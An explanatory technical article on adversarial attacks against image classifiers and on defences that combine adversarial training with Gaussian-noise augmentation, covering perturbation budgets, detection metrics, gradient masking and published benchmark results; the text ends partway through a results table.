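# Combining adversarial training with noise augmentation to detect adversarial inputs in image classifiers

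## Adversarial inputs, random noise and what it means to detect an attack

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make it output a wrong label for a picture that looks the same to a person. One family of defences trains the network on pictures altered by an attack (adversarial training) together with pictures containing random noise (noise augmentation). The trained network can then also help flag attacked pictures as they arrive. How well this works depends heavily on the attack used to test it and on what counts as success.

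### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability. That probability is the network's confidence. The margin is the difference between the two highest logits.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found a barely visible change of this kind for every image and every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a different set of images. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small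 Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that makes the model give a wrong output.

"Slightly" needs a number. Write x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, each a list of d pixel values. Two measures of the distance between them dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both:

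- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each value, add the squares and take the root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an L∞ limit may alter every pixel, provided that none moves further than the limit.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use, and interpreting it requires both the norm and the pixel scale. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8 on the first scale is 8/255 on the second. The norm matters because the same ε allows different amounts of change under different norms. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. When Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested one defence under both norms in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics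 Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, their L2 budget was 128/255, or about 0.5. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is a smaller number, but it lets the attacker move more than three times as far in L2 distance. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source library of attacks and defences, lists two methods for this case. The attacker can train a surrogate model, attack it and rely on the result transferring to the target, or can estimate the gradients by sending the target many queries. Intermediate settings, where the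 attacker knows the training data or the architecture but not the weights, are called grey-box.

On CIFAR-10, the best network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) classified 46% of images correctly under the paper's strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box transfer attacks. Reporting only black-box accuracy makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

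An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) explains that when the defence includes a detector, the attacker must alter the image so that the classifier mislabels it and the detector labels it benign. White-box and adaptive are therefore separate properties. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier but ignores the detector is running a white-box attack that is not adaptive, and many published detection rates come from this setting.

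Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output the label the attacker chose.

### How the standard attacks work

Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, J(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the image to increase the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to do this.

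The simplest method uses that information once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss, so it reaches the L∞ limit in a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those mistakes. Detection therefore can't rely on fooled networks having low confidence.

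The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and, after each step, clips the image back to within ε of the original. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one intensity level per step and used ten steps when ε was 8 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that a single FGSM step halved a standard network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. Iterated attacks fooled the network more often, with finer changes, at most of the values they tried.

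Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, usually started from a random point inside the budget. A label such as PGD-10 gives the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using gradients alone will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. Their experiments and conjecture cover attacks on the classifier's loss, but not attacks that must also evade a detector.

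Two further attacks drop the fixed budget and look for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear around the current image, jumps to the nearest point where the label would change under that approximation, and repeats until the real label changes. It carries no guarantee of finding the true minimum, but on one ImageNet network its changes were about 25 times smaller than those of FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack in its L2 form minimizes

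‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ falls to zero only once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct one's by a chosen amount κ, and a search finds the smallest workable weight c.

The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ set to zero and DeepFool both stop just past the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the output label changes, so the images they produce have thin margins. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its steps and budget allow, and can end far past the boundary. Setting κ high also pushes the Carlini-Wagner attack farther past it. A detector that looks for thin margins is therefore tested on very different inputs depending on which attack its designers chose.

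### Why random noise of the same size does so little

Suppose that two images each differ from the original by exactly ε in every pixel value. The signs of the changes come from FGSM in one image and from coin flips in the other. The two changes are the same size in both norms, but they have very different effects on the classifier.

An attack can shift a linear score, a weighted sum of n pixel values, much more than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the weights have average magnitude m and each pixel value changes by ε, an attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that every term pushes the score the same way, shifting it by εmn. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero and, for weights of similar size, the typical shift is about εm√n. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of about √n, which is about 55 for a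 CIFAR-10 image.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a similar ratio holds for nonlinear networks wherever the decision boundary is flat enough. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of the length of random noise lies along the shortest path to the boundary, so the noise must be roughly √d times longer than that path to cross the boundary. That factor is about 400 for the ImageNet network in their illustration.

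Their measurements support the theory for random subspaces. They drew random subspaces, searched for the smallest fooling change within each, and compared its length with the predicted √(d/m) times the true minimum, where m is the dimension of the subspace. Across four combinations of network and dataset, the average result was within 10% of the prediction, down to subspaces with a hundredth of the full dimension. For a single random direction, the only evidence is the theorem and one pictured example. The formula also implies that mostly random noise can be dangerous if an attacker chooses a small part of it. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

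Szegedy and colleagues had already recorded the contrast on MNIST. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel made two of their small networks misclassify every image. Gaussian noise with a larger standard deviation, σ = 0.1, caused no errors, and at σ = 0.3 the error rates were 5% and 4.3%. Even at σ = 1, where the digits are hardly readable, accuracy was 51%.

Researchers still dispute the underlying cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation but not against the √d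 argument, which assumes a fairly flat decision boundary rather than a linear network. In practice, accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of accuracy under attack.

### Three aims that share the word "detection"

Nicolae and colleagues divide defences into model hardening, which aims to label the input correctly despite the attack, and runtime detection, which aims to flag the input as adversarial. The two aims need different measures, but papers on combined training often blur them, and some count either a correct label or a flag as a success.

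Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images.

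A detector is a rule that flags an input as adversarial and withholds the classifier's answer. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag any input that scores above a threshold, so each threshold gives a different pair of rates. AUROC is the area under the curve that these pairs trace, and it equals the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUROC but a poor true positive rate at the low false positive rates that a working system needs.

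The correct-or-flagged rate measures success at the third aim. It is the share of attacked inputs that do no harm because the classifier gets them right or the detector flags them.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images, and the hardened classifier classifies 540 correctly and 460 incorrectly. The detector flags 60 of the correctly classified images and 240 of the misclassified ones.

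| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, detector off | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| True positive rate, all attacked images | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| True positive rate, successful attacks only | 240 / 460 | 52% |
| Accuracy on images not flagged | 480 / 700 | 69% |
| Correct-or-flagged rate | (540 + 240) / 1,000 | 78% |

All five numbers describe the same system on the same images, and a paper could report any of them as a detection result. The two true positive rates differ because they use different definitions of "adversarial image". Kurakin and colleagues apply the term to every output of an attack, whether or not it fools the network, while the strict definition covers only those that do. The distinction matters a great deal for a hardened network but hardly at all for an undefended one, since nearly every attack on an undefended network succeeds.

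Adversarially trained networks classify more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Pang and colleagues argue that it makes more sense to reject inputs the network gets wrong than inputs someone has attacked. In their tables, a "true positive rate" of 95% means that the system keeps at least 95% of the inputs it classifies correctly, not that it catches 95% of attacks. At that setting, rejecting the least confident answers of an adversarially trained network raised accuracy under a PGD-10 attack from 53.6% on all images to 57.2% on those that remained.

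### Base rates

A detector that flags every input has a true positive rate and a correct-or-flagged rate of 100%, so neither number means much without the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate produces many false alarms for each attack detected.

If a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% screens 10,000 images, of which 1% are adversarial, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. About 16% of its 590 alarms are therefore correct. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

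Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. With a perfect true positive rate, the detector would raise 100 correct alarms and the same 495 false ones, so the share would rise to only 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5%, with the true positive rate still at 95%, would leave about 50 false alarms, and roughly two in three alarms would be correct.

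## What adversarial training and noise augmentation each do alone

Ordinary training searches for the weights θ that give the smallest average loss on a set of labelled images. Adversarial training searches for the weights that give the smallest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

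The inner problem is to find the change δ, within the budget ε, that most increases the loss on one image. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images x and labels y. Each altered image keeps its correct label, so the network learns to label an altered picture of a cat "cat". Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack such as PGD approximates the solution, and a poor approximation can ruin the result.

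### One training step

For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255. One update of the weights runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of training images.
2. With the weights fixed, it runs PGD on each image from a random starting point, moving every pixel value by 2 levels per step.
3. It computes the loss of the altered images against their correct labels, takes the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

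The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Some versions of adversarial training minimize a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, and joint training also includes noisy images.

To see what this does to a network, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treated the logits as linear near an image. If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_k that of its closest rival, an L∞ attack needs a budget of about

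(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

to reverse their order. The numerator is the margin. The denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients, and gives the rate at which the best attack closes the margin. One might expect adversarial training to widen the margin, but Shafahi and colleagues found that it narrows it. The denominator shrinks far more, so the ratio rises. A detector that treats thin margins as suspicious therefore has to cope with thinner margins on clean images too.

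The approximation works for small budgets. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of images would survive a one-step attack, and 56.2% did. On MNIST, where the budget was 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, it predicted 56.7%, but 95.3% survived.

### Cost in time and clean accuracy

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that 80,000 updates with seven-step attacks take as long as 640,000 ordinary updates. They estimate that training against strong attacks in general takes 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training.

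Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images as well. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which classifies 87.25% of clean test images correctly, with an ordinarily trained network that reaches about 95%.

The share of clean images used in training affects the size of this loss. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 83.0% after ordinary training, 73.8% after training on equal parts clean and attacked images, and 65.7% after training on attacked images only. Leaving out the clean images did not improve robustness: under their strongest attack, accuracy was 7.3% with mixed training and 6.7%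 with purely adversarial training. On MNIST, purely adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training makes a network robust to the kind of attack used in training, but much of that robustness can disappear when the attack changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that training on one of several one-step methods gave robustness to all of them. But *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that training with one-step FGSM does not improve robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD, while training with PGD improves robustness to both.

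*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) trained networks on one-step or seven-step PGD and tested them against a 20-step L2 attack with ten random restarts. The one-step networks had higher robust accuracy at small perturbation budgets but lower robust accuracy at large ones.

Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on images changed in ways no attacker designed. On CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for the adversarially trained network and 85.7% for the ordinary one. In severe fog, the figures were 44.2% and 76.6%. The gap was larger on MNIST images with random pixels turned black, where the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 27.5% and the ordinary network's was 81.4%. The adversarially trained MNIST network was also less accurate in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues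 think it had learned to round pixel values towards black or white, which removes small L∞ changes but does not help with larger ones.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a defect in which a network's gradients don't lead an attack to misclassified inputs, even though such inputs exist close to the original image. The network then scores well in tests that follow the gradient and badly in other tests.

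Training on one-step attacks often causes gradient masking. FGSM's full-size steps can only reach the corners of the box of permitted images, and training lowers the loss at the corner the gradient points to. The network can achieve this by becoming correct throughout the box, or its loss surface can bend close to the image so that the gradient points to a harmless corner. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) describes these bends as small curvature artifacts that keep a one-step attack from finding a strong change. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise reports that existing one-step methods converge to solutions that only appear robust.

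Starting FGSM from a random point in the box makes the bends less effective, and with careful tuning this brought one-step training close to PGD training, but the remedy is fragile. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to nearly 0% under PGD while climbing rapidly under FGSM. A developer who monitors only FGSM would mistake the collapse for progress. Schwinn and colleagues also found that networks trained this way often had no robustness to attacks that don't use the network's own gradients.

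Such attacks are the usual test for masking. SPSA, which Schwinn and colleagues used, estimates a direction from the network's outputs on many slightly altered inputs. *Square Attack* (2019) presents a method that tries random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. This method cut robust accuracy to near zero in a single run on a defence where masking defeats PGD. Schwinn and colleagues therefore count only a network's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks.

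### Noise augmentation

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training on random noise instead of attacks:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_{η ~ N(0, σ²)} J(θ, x + η, y)

Noise augmentation minimizes the average loss over random changes η instead of the maximum loss over permitted changes. Ten noisy copies of each training image, with their correct labels, approximated this average. The noise had σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10 on a 0-to-1 scale. Drawing random numbers takes far less compute than running an attack.

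Gaussian noise was expected to help in two ways. First, it covers many directions around each image, whereas adversarial training strengthens the network in only a few, usually one. Second, it should smooth the network's confidence. An ordinary network can be very confident in regions where it has no training data. The density of Gaussian noise falls gradually with distance from the image, so confidence should too. Uniform noise would cover as many directions, but its density doesn't fall gradually.

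They illustrated this on toy data with two values per example, where confidence did fall smoothly. The argument is harder to extend to images. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a length close to 2.8. Adversarial examples lie at much shorter distances, where there are hardly any noisy copies, so the network has little to learn from there.

Even so, the noise had a smoothing effect on MNIST. The average length of the loss gradient at the test images was 0.024 after noise augmentation, 0.061 after ordinary training and 0.075 after FGSM training. In a white-box test that enlarged an FGSM change until the predicted label switched, the noise-trained network needed a change about twice as large as the undefended one did.

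The evidence for robustness is weaker. Every white-box attack in the paper was a form of FGSM, and the adversarial training that was compared with noise training also used FGSM. The tests with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner used images made against a different, undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network classified 76.8% of the transferred DeepFool images correctly, which was more than the other defences but less than the 77.8% for the network with no defence.

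Shafahi and colleagues later ran the missing test on MNIST. Under a 40-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, no network trained on noise alone exceeded 14% robust accuracy, compared with 93% for adversarial training. The same noise-trained networks scored between 81% and 90% on attacks transferred from an ordinary network, so the weakness would not have shown up in black-box tests alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had already reported that training with random noise instead of adversarial images didn't improve robustness.

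### How noise errors reveal the distance to the boundary

Ford and colleagues give a formula that converts an error rate under Gaussian noise into D, the L2 distance from a clean image to the decision boundary. The formula assumes that the boundary is flat near the image. The noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value.

As in the argument of Fawzi and colleagues, only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary matters. Along any single direction, Gaussian noise is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy image ends up on the wrong side when this one component exceeds D. Its error rate μ is therefore

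μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 from the image. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. A classifier can therefore label the image correctly under 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still misclassify it after a deliberate change of about 0.23.

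Lowering the error rate further helps surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the boundary. The error rate would have to fall to about one in four million to move the boundary beyond 0.5, the L2 budget in Pang and colleagues' tests. A developer who tries 1,000 noisy copies of an image and sees no errors cannot tell whether the error rate is anywhere near that low.

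Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line, but individual cases varied. In one CIFAR-10 example, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246, but a targeted attack succeeded at 0.189 and an untargeted one at 0.024.

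A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If the network errs on a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A network that makes occasional mistakes in noise therefore can't keep most noisy copies far from an error, though the theorem doesn't cover the clean original.

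Under the formula, the only way to gain distance is to train with a larger σ and keep the error rate low. Networks have trouble doing this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of the training images correctly in that noise but only 77.5% of the test images. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy was 62.2%. If an image had a 22.5% error rate at σ = 0.15, a flat boundary would be only 0.11 away. This isn't an estimate for a typical image, because error rates differ a lot between images, but it shows how quickly errors reduce the benefit of a larger σ.

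In these experiments, both kinds of training increased noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error. Noise augmentation increased tolerance more, and adversarial training increased distance more. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the formula, because its errors were farther away than the formula predicted from its noise tolerance, and noise augmentation alone doesn't provide that extra distance.

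### Noise as a check for masked gradients

A defence that moves the decision boundary away from the images should usually also raise accuracy in Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences this way, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding, and none improved accuracy in noise. Earlier work had shown that these defences make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the nearby errors. The test is quick and needs no attack, so running it before publication could have exposed this weakness.

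The test has limits in both directions. The adversarially trained MNIST network fails it but stays robust within its L∞ budget. The bigger problem for noise augmentation is that a network trained on noise will do well in noise whether or not its gradients mislead an attacker, so passing the test doesn't rule out misleading gradients in a defence that includes noise in its training.

### Label smoothing with noise as a replacement for adversarial training

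Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that penalizing differences between the logits of pairs of clean images was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Shafahi and colleagues then combined Gaussian noise with two other simple techniques in the best-known attempt to do without adversarial examples in training.

Label smoothing replaces the all-or-nothing training label with one that gives every class some probability. With smoothing strength α and N classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 1 − α + α/N and every other class gets α/N. At α = 0.95, the value used on CIFAR-10, the targets are 14.5% for the correct class and 9.5% for each of the other nine. Logit squeezing keeps the original labels and adds a penalty for large logits. Both methods imitate the small logits of an adversarially trained network.

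On MNIST, robust accuracy against 40-step PGD was 0% with label smoothing alone and below 14% with noise alone. Combining the two raised it to 79% at α = 0.5 and up to 84% with much longer training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller and better aligned gradients.

However, small gradients alone don't show that a classifier is robust. Dividing every logit by ten also divides the margin and the gradients by ten, but doesn't move the decision boundary. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) also attributes the benefit of label smoothing to smaller gradient differences, and claims that benefit "at least against gradient-based attack methods", a qualification that turned out to be important.

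The headline claim was about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. That result came from a network trained with logit squeezing and noise (49.7% compared with 46.9%). No label-smoothing network exceeded 43% under the same attack. The logit-squeezing network was also more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images, at 90.5% compared with 87.25%.

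Shafahi and colleagues found that nine random restarts hardly affected the squeezed network, but raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its robust accuracy to 40.9%. They acknowledged that adversarial training was more robust against the 1,000-step attack. They still argued that the squeezed network's gradients were sound, partly because the loss surface looked smooth around eight images. They reported no test that combined the extra steps with the extra restarts.

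Mosbach and colleagues had combined the two in the previous year, on networks they trained themselves with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise. They also searched for the most damaging step size. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images:

| Network | Standard PGD, one start | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
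| CIFAR-10, squeezing with noise | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The strongest attack used 200 steps and 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps and 100 restarts on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, squeezing with noise appears to beat adversarial training comfortably under the standard attack, but it does worse than adversarial training under the stronger one. A single run of SPSA would have missed most of this weakness, since it left the squeezed networks with 54.1% and 13.6% accuracy. SPSA avoids using the network's own gradients, but that is not enough when the loss surface has many local peaks and only a good starting point leads to an error.

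These results show that the same method can produce large false gains, but they don't directly refute the 50% figure, because the CIFAR-10 network was smaller, the budget was twice as large, and the squeezing was set differently. Later work on label smoothing found similar problems. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports up to 75% robust accuracy under PGD for a smoothed CIFAR-10 network, but that network failed against attacks transferred from an ordinary one. *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021) concludes that Gaussian noise with label smoothing does not make a network more robust. Under the paper's own measure, the performance of some falsely robust networks fell by up to 32%.

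Adding adversarial examples to training does not always prevent gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced masking during adversarial training by combining one-step attacks, a larger random start and label smoothing. More recent work supplements adversarial training with smoothing. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjust the amount of smoothing to each image's difficulty, because they found that adversarially trained networks fit the hardest images only by memorizing their labels.

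## Ways to combine adversarial and noisy examples in training

The simplest combination adds the losses of the two kinds of training. In the notation of the previous section, the joint loss is

L(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ w_c · J(θ, x, y) + w_n · E_{η ~ N(0, σ²)} J(θ, x + η, y) + w_a · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The combined training loss is a weighted sum of the loss on the clean image, the average loss over noisy copies and the worst loss within the attacker's budget. All three terms use the correct label, and their respective weights, w_c, w_n and w_a, sum to one. Setting w_a to one gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and setting w_n to one gives the noise augmentation of Zantedeschi and colleagues. A developer can set intermediate weights by choosing the proportion of each type of image in a batch. For example, a batch of 50 clean, 25 noisy and 25 attacked images gives weights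 of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

The joint loss adds separate terms for noisy and attacked images, so no training image is both. Other methods apply noise and attack to the same image, put the noise inside the network, or train the noise to cause errors. Researchers measured different things when testing these methods, and none of the results is a detection rate.

| Where the noise enters | What the network trains on | What the main results measure |
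|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | x + η and x + δ | Accuracy on a mix of clean and altered images |
| Before the attack step | x + η + δ, with δ computed at x + η | Robust accuracy |
| After an attack on the noise-averaged classifier | x + δ + η | Certified accuracy |
| Inside the layers | x + δ, with noisy weights or layer outputs | Robust accuracy |
| From a trained generator | x + η, with η drawn from the generator | Tolerance of image corruption |

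### Separate noisy copies in the training set

In *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (2021), Lal, Rehman and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina. The task was to classify diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina's blood vessels, as minor, moderate or severe. They expanded 1,000 photographs to 6,497 by flipping and rotating them, and fine-tuned the DarkNet-53 network.

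Lal and colleagues altered the images with the FGSM attack, the DeepFool attack and speckle noise. Speckle noise turns each pixel value I into I + n·I, where n is random with mean zero. They call it an attack, but it uses no information about the network, so training on it is a form of noise augmentation. Three of their networks each trained on half original images and half images altered by one method. A fourth trained on equal quarters of original, FGSM, DeepFool and speckle-noise images.

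The fourth network labelled 92% of its test images correctly, compared with 62% for the FGSM mix, 52% for the speckle mix and 66% for the DeepFool mix. Each network had its own test set, which included unaltered images and matched its training mix, so the gap between 62% and 92% doesn't measure the benefit of mixing.

The labels that Lal and colleagues list for each class and type of alteration allow a fairer comparison. The table counts how many of the three classes each network labelled correctly:

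| Training images | FGSM | Speckle noise | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original and FGSM | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Original and speckle noise | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Original and DeepFool | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All four kinds | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each network trained on a single alteration did best on that alteration, and only the network trained on the full mix classified all nine cases correctly. This is weak evidence of robustness because Lal and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget and appear to have made the attacked images once, before training, instead of attacking each retrained network. They also don't say whether flipped copies of one photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. The 99% accuracy in their abstract comes from a separate defence that adds hand-designed texture features.

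Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, left out the adversarial term. They fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on compressed images with added Gaussian noise, and compared them with fast forms of adversarial training. Under PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 4/255, their network had 28.4% robust accuracy, compared with 30.2% for one-step adversarial training that took about as long. Doubling the number of passes through the training set raised their network's robust accuracy to 30.9%, but increased training time from 11.5 to 22 hours. Accuracy on clean images was 63% to 64% for their network and 55.5% for one-step adversarial training. The robust accuracy figures are hard to interpret because compression can mask the gradients that PGD uses.

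### Noise before the attack step

Several methods add noise before the FGSM step to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse to which one-step adversarial training is prone. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write these methods in a common form:

δ = ψ( η + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + η, y)) )

Here η is random noise, α is the step size, and ψ either clips the total change to the budget or leaves it unchanged. The network then trains on x + δ with the correct label.

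Random-start FGSM draws each value of the noise η uniformly between −ε and ε, then clips the result, which cancels part of the attack. For example, if ε and the step size α are both 8 levels and the attack raises a pixel value that the noise has already raised by 6, clipping allows only 2 more. If the noise has lowered the value, the full step is kept. Averaged over all noise values, the step contributes 6 levels instead of 8. Doubling the noise range to ±16 while still clipping would weaken the attack further, cutting the average contribution to 4.

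The method that de Jorge and colleagues propose, N-FGSM, drops the clipping and treats the noisy image as the starting point:

1. The program adds noise, drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε, to every pixel value.
2. It computes the gradient at the noisy image and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It trains the network on the result with the correct label.

A training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 3ε in each pixel value, although the attacker at test time is limited to ε.

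The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts. GradAlign is a one-step method with an extra penalty that keeps the gradients around each image aligned.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.1% | 46.1% | 1 |
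| GradAlign | 81.9% | 48.1% | 3 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 1 |

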